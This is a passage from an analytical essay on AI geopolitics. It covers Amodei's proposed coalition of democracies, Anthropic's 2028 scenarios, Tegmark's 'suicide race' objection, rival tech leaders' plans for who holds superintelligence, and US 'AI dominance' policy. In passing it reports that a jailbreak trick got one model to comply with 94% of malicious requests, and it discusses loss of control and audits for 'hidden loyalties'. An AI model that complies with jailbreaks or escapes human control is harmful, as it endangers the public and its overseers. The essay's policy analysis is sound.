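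Someone also has to enforce the limits. Amodei supports new civil liberties laws and perhaps a constitutional amendment, neither of which a company can enact. For AI companies, he writes that "there may be value" in public commitments not to stockpile military hardware, use their products for propaganda, or let individuals use huge amounts of compute without accountability. He doesn't make these commitments on Anthropic's behalf. According to The Decoder, critics pointed to Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon, with which the company later had a dispute, and to its partnership with Palantir, which helps the US immigration agency track migrants. Neither arrangement necessarily crosses Amodei's lines, but that judgment depends heavily on who interprets "more like our autocratic adversaries".

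### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published on 14 May, is the company's most detailed account of the lead it wants. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies are far ahead in compute but only several months ahead in model quality. It cites an estimate that Huawei, the leading Chinese chipmaker, would produce 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic thinks Chinese developers stay close because they are talented, smuggle chips, rent chips abroad and distil American models. It says that if Washington stopped the smuggling, renting and distillation, it "may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead".

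Anthropic describes the competition as having four fronts:

- intelligence, meaning who builds the most capable models;
- domestic adoption, or how well each country uses AI in its economy and government;
- global distribution, or whose chips and models the rest of the world runs on;
- resilience, meaning political stability while AI changes the economy.

Anthropic considers model intelligence the most important factor, but thinks China could make up for slightly weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them more cheaply. It expects "an ongoing contest for advantage" rather than a race with a finish line "after which one side will conclusively secure victory".

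In the scenario Anthropic fears, Washington does nothing and Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones in 2028. China quickly uses them in its army and economy, and its hackers get deeper into other countries' infrastructure. Cheap Chinese data centres spread, especially in poorer markets, and give Beijing influence there. In the scenario Anthropic wants, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and "the lead is growing". When an American company makes a breakthrough in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030.

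Anthropic expects democracies to use the time a lead would give them to set the rules and norms for frontier AI. They would also sell American AI to most of the world, leaving Chinese companies with "a narrow group of autocracies". They would repair their computer systems and push out Chinese hackers, while America's "overwhelming AI advantage" deterred aggression. The United States would gain leverage over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. Anthropic also expects a bigger lead to attract more partners, who would in turn strengthen it.

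This account describes much less sharing than *Machines of Loving Grace* does. Other countries gain access as customers, and might also gain security and economic growth, but Anthropic promises them no share of the profits and no vote on what American companies build. It wants to "lock in" American infrastructure abroad now to deny China a foothold. That is a reasonable commercial and strategic aim, but locked-in customers have less control than those who can switch suppliers.

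It is less clear whether Anthropic is asking for a decisive advantage. It argues that more compute turns into better algorithms "and from there into a durable lead in AI itself", so it believes that leads compound. A month later, Amodei said that a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind would be like Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. A two-year lead that was still growing would soon reach three years. If leads compound like this, it is hard to see why the contest would have no finish line. Anthropic's emphasis on adoption partly explains it, since a country with better models could still use them badly. But without a finish line, there is also no point at which the leader could safely let others catch up, and Anthropic doesn't describe one.

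In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026), who writes about education and AI, asks what it means to lead in AI, on which capabilities, by how much and for how long. Anthropic gives the size of the lead in months but doesn't explain how a lead of that size would give democracies power over China. It calls a lead a "fundamental prerequisite" for getting "favorable terms" from authoritarian states but doesn't say what terms democracies would seek. These could range from a ban on AI-designed pathogens to the end of one-party rule, and Beijing would respond very differently to each.

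Anthropic also claims that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when America has a large lead. Part of its argument is that a close race would push companies to release models before testing them properly and make governments afraid to regulate. It reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of the previous year. In an American government test, a common trick for bypassing safeguards got DeepSeek's R1-0528 model to comply with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures suggest that Chinese developers have been less careful, which is a reason to want talks, but they don't show that a bigger American lead would make the talks go better.

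There are plausible arguments for and against this claim. A country far ahead can slow down with less risk of being overtaken, and it has more to offer, such as chips or access to its models. But a country far behind that accepted a joint slowdown would be agreeing to stay behind, and it might prefer to put everything it had into catching up. By most estimates, the American lead was still under 12 months in late 2026, so nobody has tested the claim under the conditions Anthropic describes.

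### The terms of joining and American leadership

In June, Amodei proposed more definite terms for the coalition in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Members would freely share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other while denying them to adversaries. They would coordinate their safety rules, defend each other with AI and cooperate to deal with job losses. They would also speed up the spread of AI's economic benefits, perhaps by harmonising their approval of new medicines so that drugs designed with AI reached patients sooner. The aim is to make membership as attractive as possible and staying outside less and less attractive.

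Members would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those Amodei proposes for the United States. These include a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, limits on the government's bulk purchases of personal data, and a right for anyone facing government action to get advice from an AI at least as capable as the one the government is using. Ideologically aligned democracies would join first, then countries that were "less naturally aligned but prepared to meet the coalition's standards". Ideally, the whole world would eventually join.

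A rule about how governments use AI partly answers the objection that nobody knows who counts as a democracy, because conduct is easier to check than a label. The rule would admit a monarchy that followed it and exclude an elected government that spied on everyone. But Amodei doesn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a member that later broke the rule. By his own account, American law still allowed the government to buy personal data in bulk, so on a strict reading the United States, the coalition's most important member, would have failed the test when he proposed it, though it seems unlikely that anyone would have kept it out.

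The position of undemocratic countries with large data centres is also unclear. In January Amodei listed them as a risk because their governments could seize the machines and the AI running on them. He added that companies from democracies often build those data centres. Under the June terms, such a country could be a partner if it accepted the standards, or it could be an outsider with some of the coalition's best hardware on its territory.

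China faces a different kind of uncertainty, because the condition for admission has changed. In 2024 an adversary had to give up competing with the democracies, whereas in June 2026 it had to give up AI-powered repression. A Chinese government might conceivably accept a subordinate position in AI but keep its surveillance state, or give up the surveillance state but continue to compete. Amodei also suggested in the January essay that autocracy might become unacceptable as a form of government once powerful AI existed. If the coalition adopted that view, the CCP could not meet its standards without giving up power.

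Other critics doubt that this would be a coalition of equals. A writer in Current Affairs objects that Amodei divides the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. The writer also says Amodei is helping to give AI's power to "the world's most lethal military machine", under a president who had just invaded one country and was trying to starve another. The complaint is partly about Donald Trump, but it would apply under other presidents too, because the coalition's other members would have to trust whoever American voters choose next. Amodei also observes that safeguards are eroding in some democracies.

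Anthropic's own scenario strengthens the objection, because every frontier developer in its preferred 2028 is in the United States, and the United States is the country that gains leverage over Beijing. Amodei replies in the June essay that members would be sovereign states, "with each nation retaining full authority over its own affairs". That would stop Washington from governing Belgium, for example, but it wouldn't give Belgium a say in what American companies train or how the American military uses it. Amodei doesn't propose a council, a voting rule or a veto.

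The allies would have some bargaining power at first. Anthropic lists Taiwan's TSMC, South Korea's Samsung and the Netherlands' ASML among the companies that built the lead in chips, and their governments could threaten to withhold what those companies make. That threat would weaken if American AI could design replacements. Anthropic expects frontier AI to speed up semiconductor research, so the allies may have the most bargaining power before the coalition wins. If they want a say in how it uses a decisive advantage, they would be wise to secure a written agreement early.

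### Whether slowing down fits with a lead

The entente depends on "scaling quickly", and in January Amodei still called stopping AI or even substantially slowing it "fundamentally untenable". By September he had changed his mind about speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. One of his reasons was how fast AI had been advancing since about the summer. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that he wants independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally global coordination, but not a halt to training.

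Dario Amodei had already argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that denying China chips would slow its progress by a few years. Democracies could use that buffer to build AI more carefully, he wrote, while still "comfortably" beating the autocracies.

The size of the lead limits how much extra time developers can gain for safety by slowing down. If American developers were 12 months ahead and halved their pace while Chinese developers kept theirs, the lead would be gone after 24 months. In that time the Americans would have done 12 months' worth of work at their old speed, so they would have gained one extra year for safety and lost the whole lead. With a 24-month lead, they would gain two years. If chip controls halved China's pace as well, the Americans could go at half speed without losing any capability relative to China.

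Democracies can therefore slow down and keep their lead if rivals slow down too, whether by agreement or because they can't get chips. Otherwise, they have to choose between slowing down and keeping their full lead. They could give up only part of it, but Amodei didn't say how large a lead "comfortably" means. The trade-off may be easier than the example suggests, because Anthropic says Chinese developers rely heavily on distilling American models. If so, slower American progress would also give them less to copy.

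Commentators disagree about whether the West can slow down AI development without losing its lead. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the West's position. Trump rejected Anthropic's slowdown proposal, and Leavy (2026) sides with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support for it. Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI and shut the country out of global AI governance. This is only one newspaper's response, but it is what one would expect from a country that thinks a slowdown would keep it in second place.

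Anthropic's motives matter here because it profits if its competitors fall behind. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that AI companies have promoted the story of a race with China to win contracts, looser regulation and export controls, though it accepts that some advocates sincerely believe it. Anthropic's call for export controls is weak evidence of sincerity, because the controls weaken its competitors while Nvidia loses the sales. Its call for binding safety tests and slower frontier development could hurt Anthropic more. The company committed itself to the embedded evaluators without waiting for others, which is modest evidence that it is sincere. It made no comparable promise to slow down alone, and in February it had dropped an earlier pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate.

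### Tegmark's objection

MIT physicist and AI researcher Max Tegmark argued against the entente in *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024), soon after Amodei proposed it. He claims that if the West races to build AGI, China will almost certainly do the same, and both will neglect safety. He calls this a "suicide race" because, unlike in an ordinary arms race, both sides lose if either one finishes. In his view, humans are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so an American victory would put neither America nor its allies in charge.

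Amodei agrees that humans could lose control of AI, but thinks this is much less certain. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he criticises people who treat "a vague conceptual argument" about AI's incentives as proof that it will seek power. He considers misaligned AI a real danger that careful work can reduce. He argues that if companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would "simply keep going", and he sees no way to enforce an agreement with them. Unlike Tegmark, who expects China to race because the West does, Amodei expects it to race regardless.

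An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice depends on these two judgements. A good future scores 100, a world led by the CCP scores 20 and a loss of control scores 0. If democracies race, they win unless control is lost. If they hold back, there is a 30% chance that China does too, which leads to the good future. Otherwise China races alone, with the same risk of losing control. If that risk is 10%, racing has an expected score of 90 and holding back about 43. If it is 80%, racing scores 20 and holding back about 33. The two options score the same when the risk is about 65%, but that figure falls to about 17% if there is an 80% chance that China would hold back. Someone who shared Amodei's view of the technology could therefore still side with Tegmark if they thought China was more likely to hold back.

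The events of 2026 have moved Amodei some way towards Tegmark's position. He now agrees that safety work can't keep up with the current speed of development, and according to Alberto he cites the hack of the AI company Hugging Face as a sign that developers are not fully in control of their systems. The two are still far apart, because Amodei would slow down but continue building, while Tegmark would prohibit AGI until its developers could give quantitative safety guarantees, as jet engine makers must. Bauschard accepts that the United States can't stop alone, but asks why we should assume it would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength.

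Tegmark himself proposes that countries go "full steam ahead" with "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific goals. He thinks the United States and China would each adopt safety standards out of self-interest, as they did for drugs and aircraft, without needing to trust each other first. This would avoid a race for a decisive advantage if both governments believed that AGI was uncontrollable. But once they had standards, Tegmark expects them to have an incentive to cooperate in "strong-arming the rest of the world" into following. Other countries might be much safer under that arrangement than under the entente, but they would have no more control over AI and would have to persuade two great powers instead of one.

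## Technology leaders on who should hold superintelligence

Amodei wants a coalition of states to lead in AI. Among other technology leaders, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, has come closest to proposing that one careful company hold superintelligence, while Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wants everyone on Earth to have it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI hold positions in between. Several of them have changed position, so the date of a quotation matters.

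### The founders' emails of 2017

Some of this disagreement goes back to an argument over who would run OpenAI. In 2017 its founders agreed that they needed a for-profit company to pay for computing. OpenAI (2024) says in its timeline of the dispute that Elon Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the job of chief executive. Musk wrote at the time that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company" but described this as temporary, according to Straight Arrow News' *OpenAI releases emails showing Elon Musk asked for control of the company*.

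Sutskever and Greg Brockman replied that the proposed structure could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. Their concern was a commitment problem. Musk had told them he didn't want that control, but they feared he would keep it anyway once AGI was close, "despite current intent to the contrary", according to the text published in Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

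Musk had also argued that the founders' greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed because they thought the company would matter much more than any individual once it was on track to AGI. The threat of leaving did prove powerful at OpenAI in 2023, but it was used to support a leader rather than to limit his power, when most of the staff threatened to quit unless the board reinstated Altman.

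In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman wrote that OpenAI existed to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one, and concluded that OpenAI shouldn't give Musk the same opportunity. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that they also hadn't "been able to fully trust" Altman's judgement and asked how AGI connected to his "political goals". OpenAI released some of the emails to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit, so the selection isn't neutral, but the passage about Altman is unflattering to the company.

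Musk left OpenAI in 2018 and launched xAI in 2023. He said xAI's aim was to understand the true nature of the universe, and argued that a very curious AI would want to keep humanity around because humans are interesting. That hope about the AI's character doesn't address who would control xAI's systems if they overtook everyone else's, and neither does his support for Amodei's slowdown in September 2026.

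### From one developer to a supervised few

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024, planning to go straight to superintelligence without selling weaker products first. If that worked, one small company would have the most powerful AI in the world before outsiders had seen it. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked in November 2025 whether this was still the plan, Sutskever answered "Maybe". He still liked being insulated from the market's "rat race", but he now thought that people can't imagine powerful AI until they see it, and that companies and governments would take safety more seriously after seeing it. Even under the original plan, he said, SSI would release its system gradually.

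Sutskever, the founder of SSI, wanted to build an AI that cares about all sentient life. Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, so this might be a poor goal for anyone who wants humans to stay in charge. Sutskever accepted that it might not be the best one. He also said it would help if the power of the strongest superintelligence were "somehow capped", though he didn't know how to do it. He thought the most likely outcome was that several developers would build such AIs at roughly the same time.

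Hassabis has long favoured a joint project, usually modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries fund and run together. In 2025 he also spoke of an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency and a UN-like body through which countries would share control over how the systems are used. According to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), he said at Davos in January 2026 that he would probably support a pause if every other company joined it, and that it had always been his "dream" for researchers to collaborate as AGI approached.

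Hassabis's latest plan is more modest. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, proposes an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates brokers under federal oversight. AI companies would at first volunteer their frontier models for testing up to 30 days before release. Later, a model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown. Its board would include independent experts and open-source representatives, but Hassabis doesn't mention seats for other countries. He hopes the plan will lead to shared international standards.

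Demis Hassabis may have lowered his ambitions because he doubts that governments will cooperate. In February 2025 he told Axios that agreeing global rules seemed "very difficult for the world to do". A more immediate reason was that the US government abruptly froze Anthropic's most powerful models with an export order in June 2026. He called this "a bit of a wake-up call", according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI*.

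Under the July plan, private companies would keep their systems and the profits, and an American body funded mostly by those companies would decide what they could release. A company that kept its best model for its own research might never have to submit it for testing, although a coordinated slowdown could still affect it. That is a large gap if a decisive advantage comes from AI that does AI research, because a developer could benefit from such a system without ever selling it.

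In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) proposes limiting what the AI can do. The systems he describes stay subordinate to people, have little autonomy and mostly specialise in one field. His example is a Microsoft diagnostic system that solved 85% of a medical journal's hardest cases, compared with about 20% for human doctors. The only company with such a system could make a lot of money, but it couldn't readily use the system to override a government. Narrow systems might therefore keep any owner from gaining a decisive advantage.

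Albergotti (2025) reports in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability. Suleyman admits that less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster, and he thinks companies and governments would have to coordinate to prevent that. He also asks who should judge whether the technology will do more good than harm, but doesn't answer.

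### Zuckerberg's superintelligence for everyone

In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025), Zuckerberg promised to bring superintelligence to everyone so that people could direct it towards "what they value in their own lives". He contrasted this with companies that would automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity to live "on a dole of its output". He also wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, Nolan (2025) took this as a sign that Meta might scale back its open models. In *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI*, Griffin and Wagner confirm that Meta later prioritized models it could keep proprietary.

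In August 2026 Zuckerberg partly returned to open releases. Meta published the weights of a model called Muse Glimmer and promised to publish those of a version of the more powerful Muse Spark within weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay by Zuckerberg from the same day, commits the company to releasing "some" open models, so Meta can choose which ones.

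In the essay, he argues mainly for a balance of power. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when they were wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are today. He thinks the same is true of business and computer security. He doesn't believe one superintelligence could be good to everyone, because people's values conflict and it would have to put some of them first. He would rather have billions of agents, each aligned to its own user's goals, and several leading developers whose models check each other.

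Zuckerberg's lawyer example works only if the lawyers are roughly equal. Meta would offer a free version and sell extra compute through an auction. A corporation that could buy a thousand times more compute than its opponent would presumably have the better lawyer, so unequal compute could replace the unequal legal skill that Zuckerberg wants to remove.

Zuckerberg does worry about a larger imbalance of this kind. An AI that improved itself, he writes, might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of electricity. With just 1% of the world's compute, it would then slightly outweigh the other 99%. He wants Meta and others to build enough compute to keep up in self-improvement while devoting the "significant majority" of it to people's own goals. Suppose they devoted 80% to people and 20% to self-improvement. If only the self-improving systems had the hundredfold gain, people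 would direct about 4% of the effective total. If the companies passed the gain on immediately, people would direct 80%. People's share therefore depends on how quickly companies share their internal advances, and Zuckerberg sets no deadline for that.

He also makes exceptions to "everyone". He wants the US government to receive unfinished versions of new models so it can strengthen critical systems, and perhaps to have "some period of advantage" in using advanced AI. He supports export controls to slow foreign laboratories and writes that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". People in China could download Meta's open models, but he wants Chinese developers to stay behind.

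Zuckerberg accepts that no one, including him, should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence. He would let Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release meets them. This is a real concession, but he controls most shareholder votes and can therefore replace the directors. Their new role also covers only releases, although he says the most dangerous scenario is companies keeping powerful models for themselves.

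Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) agrees with Zuckerberg's case for distribution but calls him the last person to trust with delivering it. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, rejects the goal itself. He told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path leads to "human replacement and disempowerment" and called for a pause. Sutskever had described to Patel how that might happen even if distribution worked perfectly. In his scenario, a person's AI earns their money, argues for their interests in politics and sends them a short report, and they reply, "Great, keep it up." The person owns the AI but no longer takes part in what it does. Sutskever's suggested remedy, which he dislikes, is for people to become partly AI through brain implants.

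### Access for users and shares for citizens

Altman also promises to put AI in as many hands as possible. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* objects that he contrasts control by a few companies with access for ordinary users and leaves out a third possibility, many competing providers. This lets OpenAI "remain a central provider" while presenting itself as decentralising power. The objection applies less to Zuckerberg, who wants competing developers and publishes some model weights. But most of Meta's billions of users would rely on a service that Meta runs, so they could use the AI but would not control it.

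The promises about money vary more. In his essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Altman proposed an American Equity Fund that would collect 2.5% of the value of large companies each year, paid in shares, and 2.5% of the value of private land, paid in cash. It would distribute both equally among adult citizens. He estimated that this could give each of 250 million Americans about $13,500 a year within a decade. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he argued for making superintelligence cheap and not letting any person, company or country have too much of it, but he proposed no such fund. OpenAI returned to the idea in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026).

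| Statement | Who would get what | Through which institution |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2021 | Adult Americans: equal parts of a 2.5% annual levy on large companies and private land | American Equity Fund |
| Altman, 2025 | Everyone: cheap access, with no stated share of profits | None named |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Every citizen: a stake in AI-driven growth, of no stated size | Public Wealth Fund |
| Meta, 2026 | Billions of users: free or affordable access, with no stated share of profits | Meta itself |
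| Suleyman, 2025 | Everyone who wants one: a cheap AI companion | None named |
| Hassabis, 2026 | Everyone: access and benefits, with no stated share | None named; "new economic models" to be worked out |

Only the 2021 proposal includes a number, an annual levy of 2.5% on large companies. It would also have changed who owns AI, because ten years of the levy would transfer more than a fifth of each company to citizens. If the shares carried votes and people kept them, citizens would get some control as well as a share of the gains. But the fund would pay only Americans.

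OpenAI's 2026 paper is broader and less definite. The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* reports that OpenAI proposes a fund that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns directly to citizens, but leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out the financing. OpenAI also suggests higher taxes on the largest capital gains, taxes on lasting AI profits and automated labour, and trials of a 32-hour week at full pay. The proposals focus on the United States, though OpenAI says the solutions "must ultimately be global". OpenAI admits that the gains from AI might concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI", but doesn't offer a percentage of its own profits to prevent this.

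The paper does address the fear in the founders' emails. OpenAI wants safeguards, including audits of models for "hidden loyalties", to prevent any individual or "internal faction" from secretly using AI to concentrate power. These safeguards might stop another attempt at personal control, but a company that adopted them all could still become too powerful.

OpenAI calls the ideas in its paper "intentionally early and exploratory". It offered research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for its models. The offer is some evidence of interest in the subject, but it costs little compared with a levy on OpenAI's shares. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who liked the suggestions on auditing and incident reporting. Calvin also noted that Brockman was the biggest donor to a political group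 opposing Alex Bores, the main sponsor of New York's AI safety law. If OpenAI's leaders pay to defeat politicians who support measures like those in the paper, their spending is better evidence of their intentions than the paper. In the same article, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment suggested that the industry put its lobbying money behind the agenda instead.

### Whether defence keeps up with attack

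The best argument for distributing superintelligence widely is that nobody can reliably choose a safe sole holder. The founders of OpenAI knew each other well and shared a mission, but still couldn't agree on whom to trust. A mistake about the character of a holder with a decisive advantage may be permanent, whereas spreading power widely limits the damage from one bad choice and lets others resist it.

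The argument for central control is strongest where one user can do enormous harm that others can't undo, but it depends on how good the defences are. In an invented example, a billion people have an AI that could help make a deadly pathogen, and ten of them try to release one. If defences have a 90% chance of stopping each attempt, there is about a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. If they have a 99.9% chance, that falls to about 1%. Suppose the alternative is a single holder who keeps the AI from everyone else but has a 10% chance of using it to become a tyrant. If the two disasters are equally bad, central control is safer with the weaker defences but not with the stronger ones.

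Zuckerberg assumes that defence will be strong because police, armies and companies will have more compute, and sometimes better models, than criminals. His assumption is most plausible for software, where defenders can find a flaw once and send the repair to every computer. He notes that companies including Hugging Face used open models to patch vulnerabilities during recent security incidents. Amodei took the Hugging Face hack as a warning about losing control. Both could be right, since open models can help with repairs after AI agents have caused damage.

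He has a harder time with biology, where he admits there are few precedents. He suggests controlling dangerous materials, speeding up new treatments and changing course if harmful examples appear. Changing course would work for a service that Meta can switch off, but not for open weights, which Meta can't recall. OpenAI's industrial policy paper includes plans for containing dangerous models whose weights are already public.

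Central control also assumes that the holder can prevent theft and leaks and stay ahead of developers who ignore its rules. Suleyman thinks containment would have to last "in perpetuity" and include every company, government and "crazy garage tinkerer". Zuckerberg's heroes include "the kid in a garage" who thought everyone should have a computer. The two may be describing the same sort of person, and who is right depends partly on what that person can build before anyone else can respond.

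Hassabis worries about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). A single project could take its time because it would have no competitor. But trying to create a single project might itself start a race, since every company and government that distrusted the likely winner would have a reason to get there first. Zuckerberg's plan avoids choosing a winner, but his insistence on speed would keep the existing race going.

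Hassabis and Zuckerberg are closer on what to do before a release than their language suggests, since both want the authorities to see new models early. Hassabis would allow up to 30 days for testing. Zuckerberg would share unfinished models during training, and warns that delaying releases "even by a month" could endanger American leadership. A month might be enough to patch a lot of critical software, but nobody has ever developed, tested and distributed a new vaccine that quickly.

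## The United States policy of AI dominance

The US government would be the strongest member of Amodei's coalition, back Hassabis's testing body and get early access to Zuckerberg's models. Since January 2025, its official policy has been AI "dominance". Donald Trump and his officials have said a lot about how to win the AI race but very little about what they would do afterwards.

### From leadership to dominance

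In October 2024 President Joe Biden issued the first national security memorandum on AI, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He wrote that the United States must "lead the world's development of safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", and that success would depend on the "preeminence" of American technology and on American leadership in developing global norms. Biden also made it policy to "promote equitable access to AI's benefits" and gave the State Department 120 days to write a strategy on international norms, including guidance on engaging competitors.

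Biden's promise of equitable access for the rest of the world was vague, with no money, quantity or deadline attached. He wanted international norms to be "as consistent as possible" with American rules and with existing agreements such as the G7's code of conduct, so other countries would partly have been adopting rules that Washington had already written. He also aimed to "preserve and expand" American advantages in AI, and his economic adviser, Lael Brainard (2024), in *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum*, called leadership in the most advanced models vital to national security.

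On 23 January 2025, three days after returning to office, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). In the first section, he gives his purpose as to "retain global leadership". In the second, he makes it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He doesn't explain the change from "leadership" to "dominance", and the order defines artificial intelligence but not dominance.

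Trump has used both "leadership" and "dominance" in his AI policy. His 2019 order on AI was titled "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", according to the list on the White House's *AI Action Plan* page. In a December 2025 order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that leadership in AI would promote American "dominance across many domains", which suggests that leadership is the means and dominance the end. In June 2026 he ordered a voluntary scheme for government scrutiny of frontier models before release. In that order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the United States "continues to lead the world". In the accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the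 aim is that it "continues to dominate globally". Officials use the two words almost interchangeably, so the choice of word proves little without its context.

The longest official account of the policy is *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, written by Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio and published by the White House on 23 July 2025. It opens with a quotation from Trump, who calls it imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and its introduction describes a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI. Trump's January order had aimed to "sustain" dominance, which implies that the United States already had it, whereas the July plan treats dominance as something still to be won. Without a definition of dominance, nobody can tell which is right or when the goal has been met. The order's aim to "enhance" dominance also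 has no upper limit. If the American lead grew from six months to twelve, the order would still require officials to increase it.

### What dominance is for

In the January order, Trump gives three purposes for dominance: human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. He doesn't say whose flourishing he means, but he had just promised "a brighter future for all Americans". The Action Plan is clearer, as its introduction promises a new golden age "for the American people". Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio expect high-paying jobs for American workers and a higher standard of living for all Americans. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reproduce the introduction with comments in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025).

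The Action Plan doesn't promise people outside the United States any share of the gains, whereas OpenAI claims to owe something to all of humanity. Governments normally put their own citizens first, and foreigners would probably still benefit as a side effect, since a drug discovered in Boston can also treat patients in Lagos.

A fourth purpose is to set standards. "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards", the three officials write, and will "reap broad economic and military benefits". An ecosystem means the chips, models, software and customers around a country's AI, so a country could have the best single model and still not set the standards. If most of the world's hospitals ran on American AI, for example, medical device makers would have to design for it, and a competitor's system would be harder to sell even if it were better. Whoever sets the standards therefore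 has some control over how other people build and use AI. On the White House's later web page, "military" benefits became "security" benefits, which sounds more defensive.

The armed forces use "dominance" in a narrower sense. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, signed an AI strategy for the former Department of Defense. In the memo, the Department of War (2026) quotes Trump's January order and commits itself to "Military AI Dominance" by becoming an "AI-first" fighting force. Hegseth describes military AI as a race "for the foreseeable future" and wants to maintain "overmatch", a military term for being clearly stronger than any opponent.

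The memo sets deadlines and names projects, so it is better evidence of US intentions than the Action Plan's introduction. Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. One of his seven priority projects, Swarm Forge, tests new ways of fighting with and against AI. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for tasks from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and striking it. He also gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. A supplier that signed such a contract could no longer use its own terms to forbid a legal military use, so the government would decide how to use the AI within the limits of the law.

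Hegseth also writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't define "alignment". He may mean whether an AI system does what its users intend, as AI researchers use the word, or he may mean agreement between different parts of a bureaucracy. If he means the first, he is accepting the danger that Amodei and Tegmark argue about, and his position is hard to reconcile with the Action Plan. The Action Plan warns that nobody can fully explain why a frontier model gives a particular answer, and partly for that reason it proposes a research programme on interpreting and controlling AI.

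In a speech in Texas, he presented the strategy as defensive, saying the United States had to dominate military AI "so no adversary can exploit this technology", as quoted in New Kerala's *US Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure Military Dominance*.

### The offer to allies

The Action Plan's third part, on diplomacy and security, contains the plan's only direct promise to other countries. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) says the United States should export its whole "AI technology stack" to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". The stack includes hardware, models, software, applications and standards. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, describes this part as recommending how to share innovations with allies, but the plan uses the word "exporting". Allies would buy access through deals that met American security requirements,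 with support from a new American AI Exports Program.

In return, Washington wants allies to adopt American export controls, help develop new ones, and stop adversaries from supplying the allies' defence industries or buying control of their defence companies. It also wants allies not to "backfill". For example, if American rules stop a California company from selling a machine to a Chinese chip factory, a Japanese company shouldn't sell the factory a similar one. US officials want agreements with allies to cover existing American controls "and all future controls", which would commit allies to rules they haven't seen.

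The plan includes penalties for allies that refuse. The United States could use the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology, or "secondary tariffs", which punish a country for its dealings with another country. The plan gives allies no comparable remedy if Washington cuts off their chips, raises the price or withdraws a model. An ally could complain and perhaps threaten to buy from China, but that threat would be weaker once its ministries and businesses depend on American systems.

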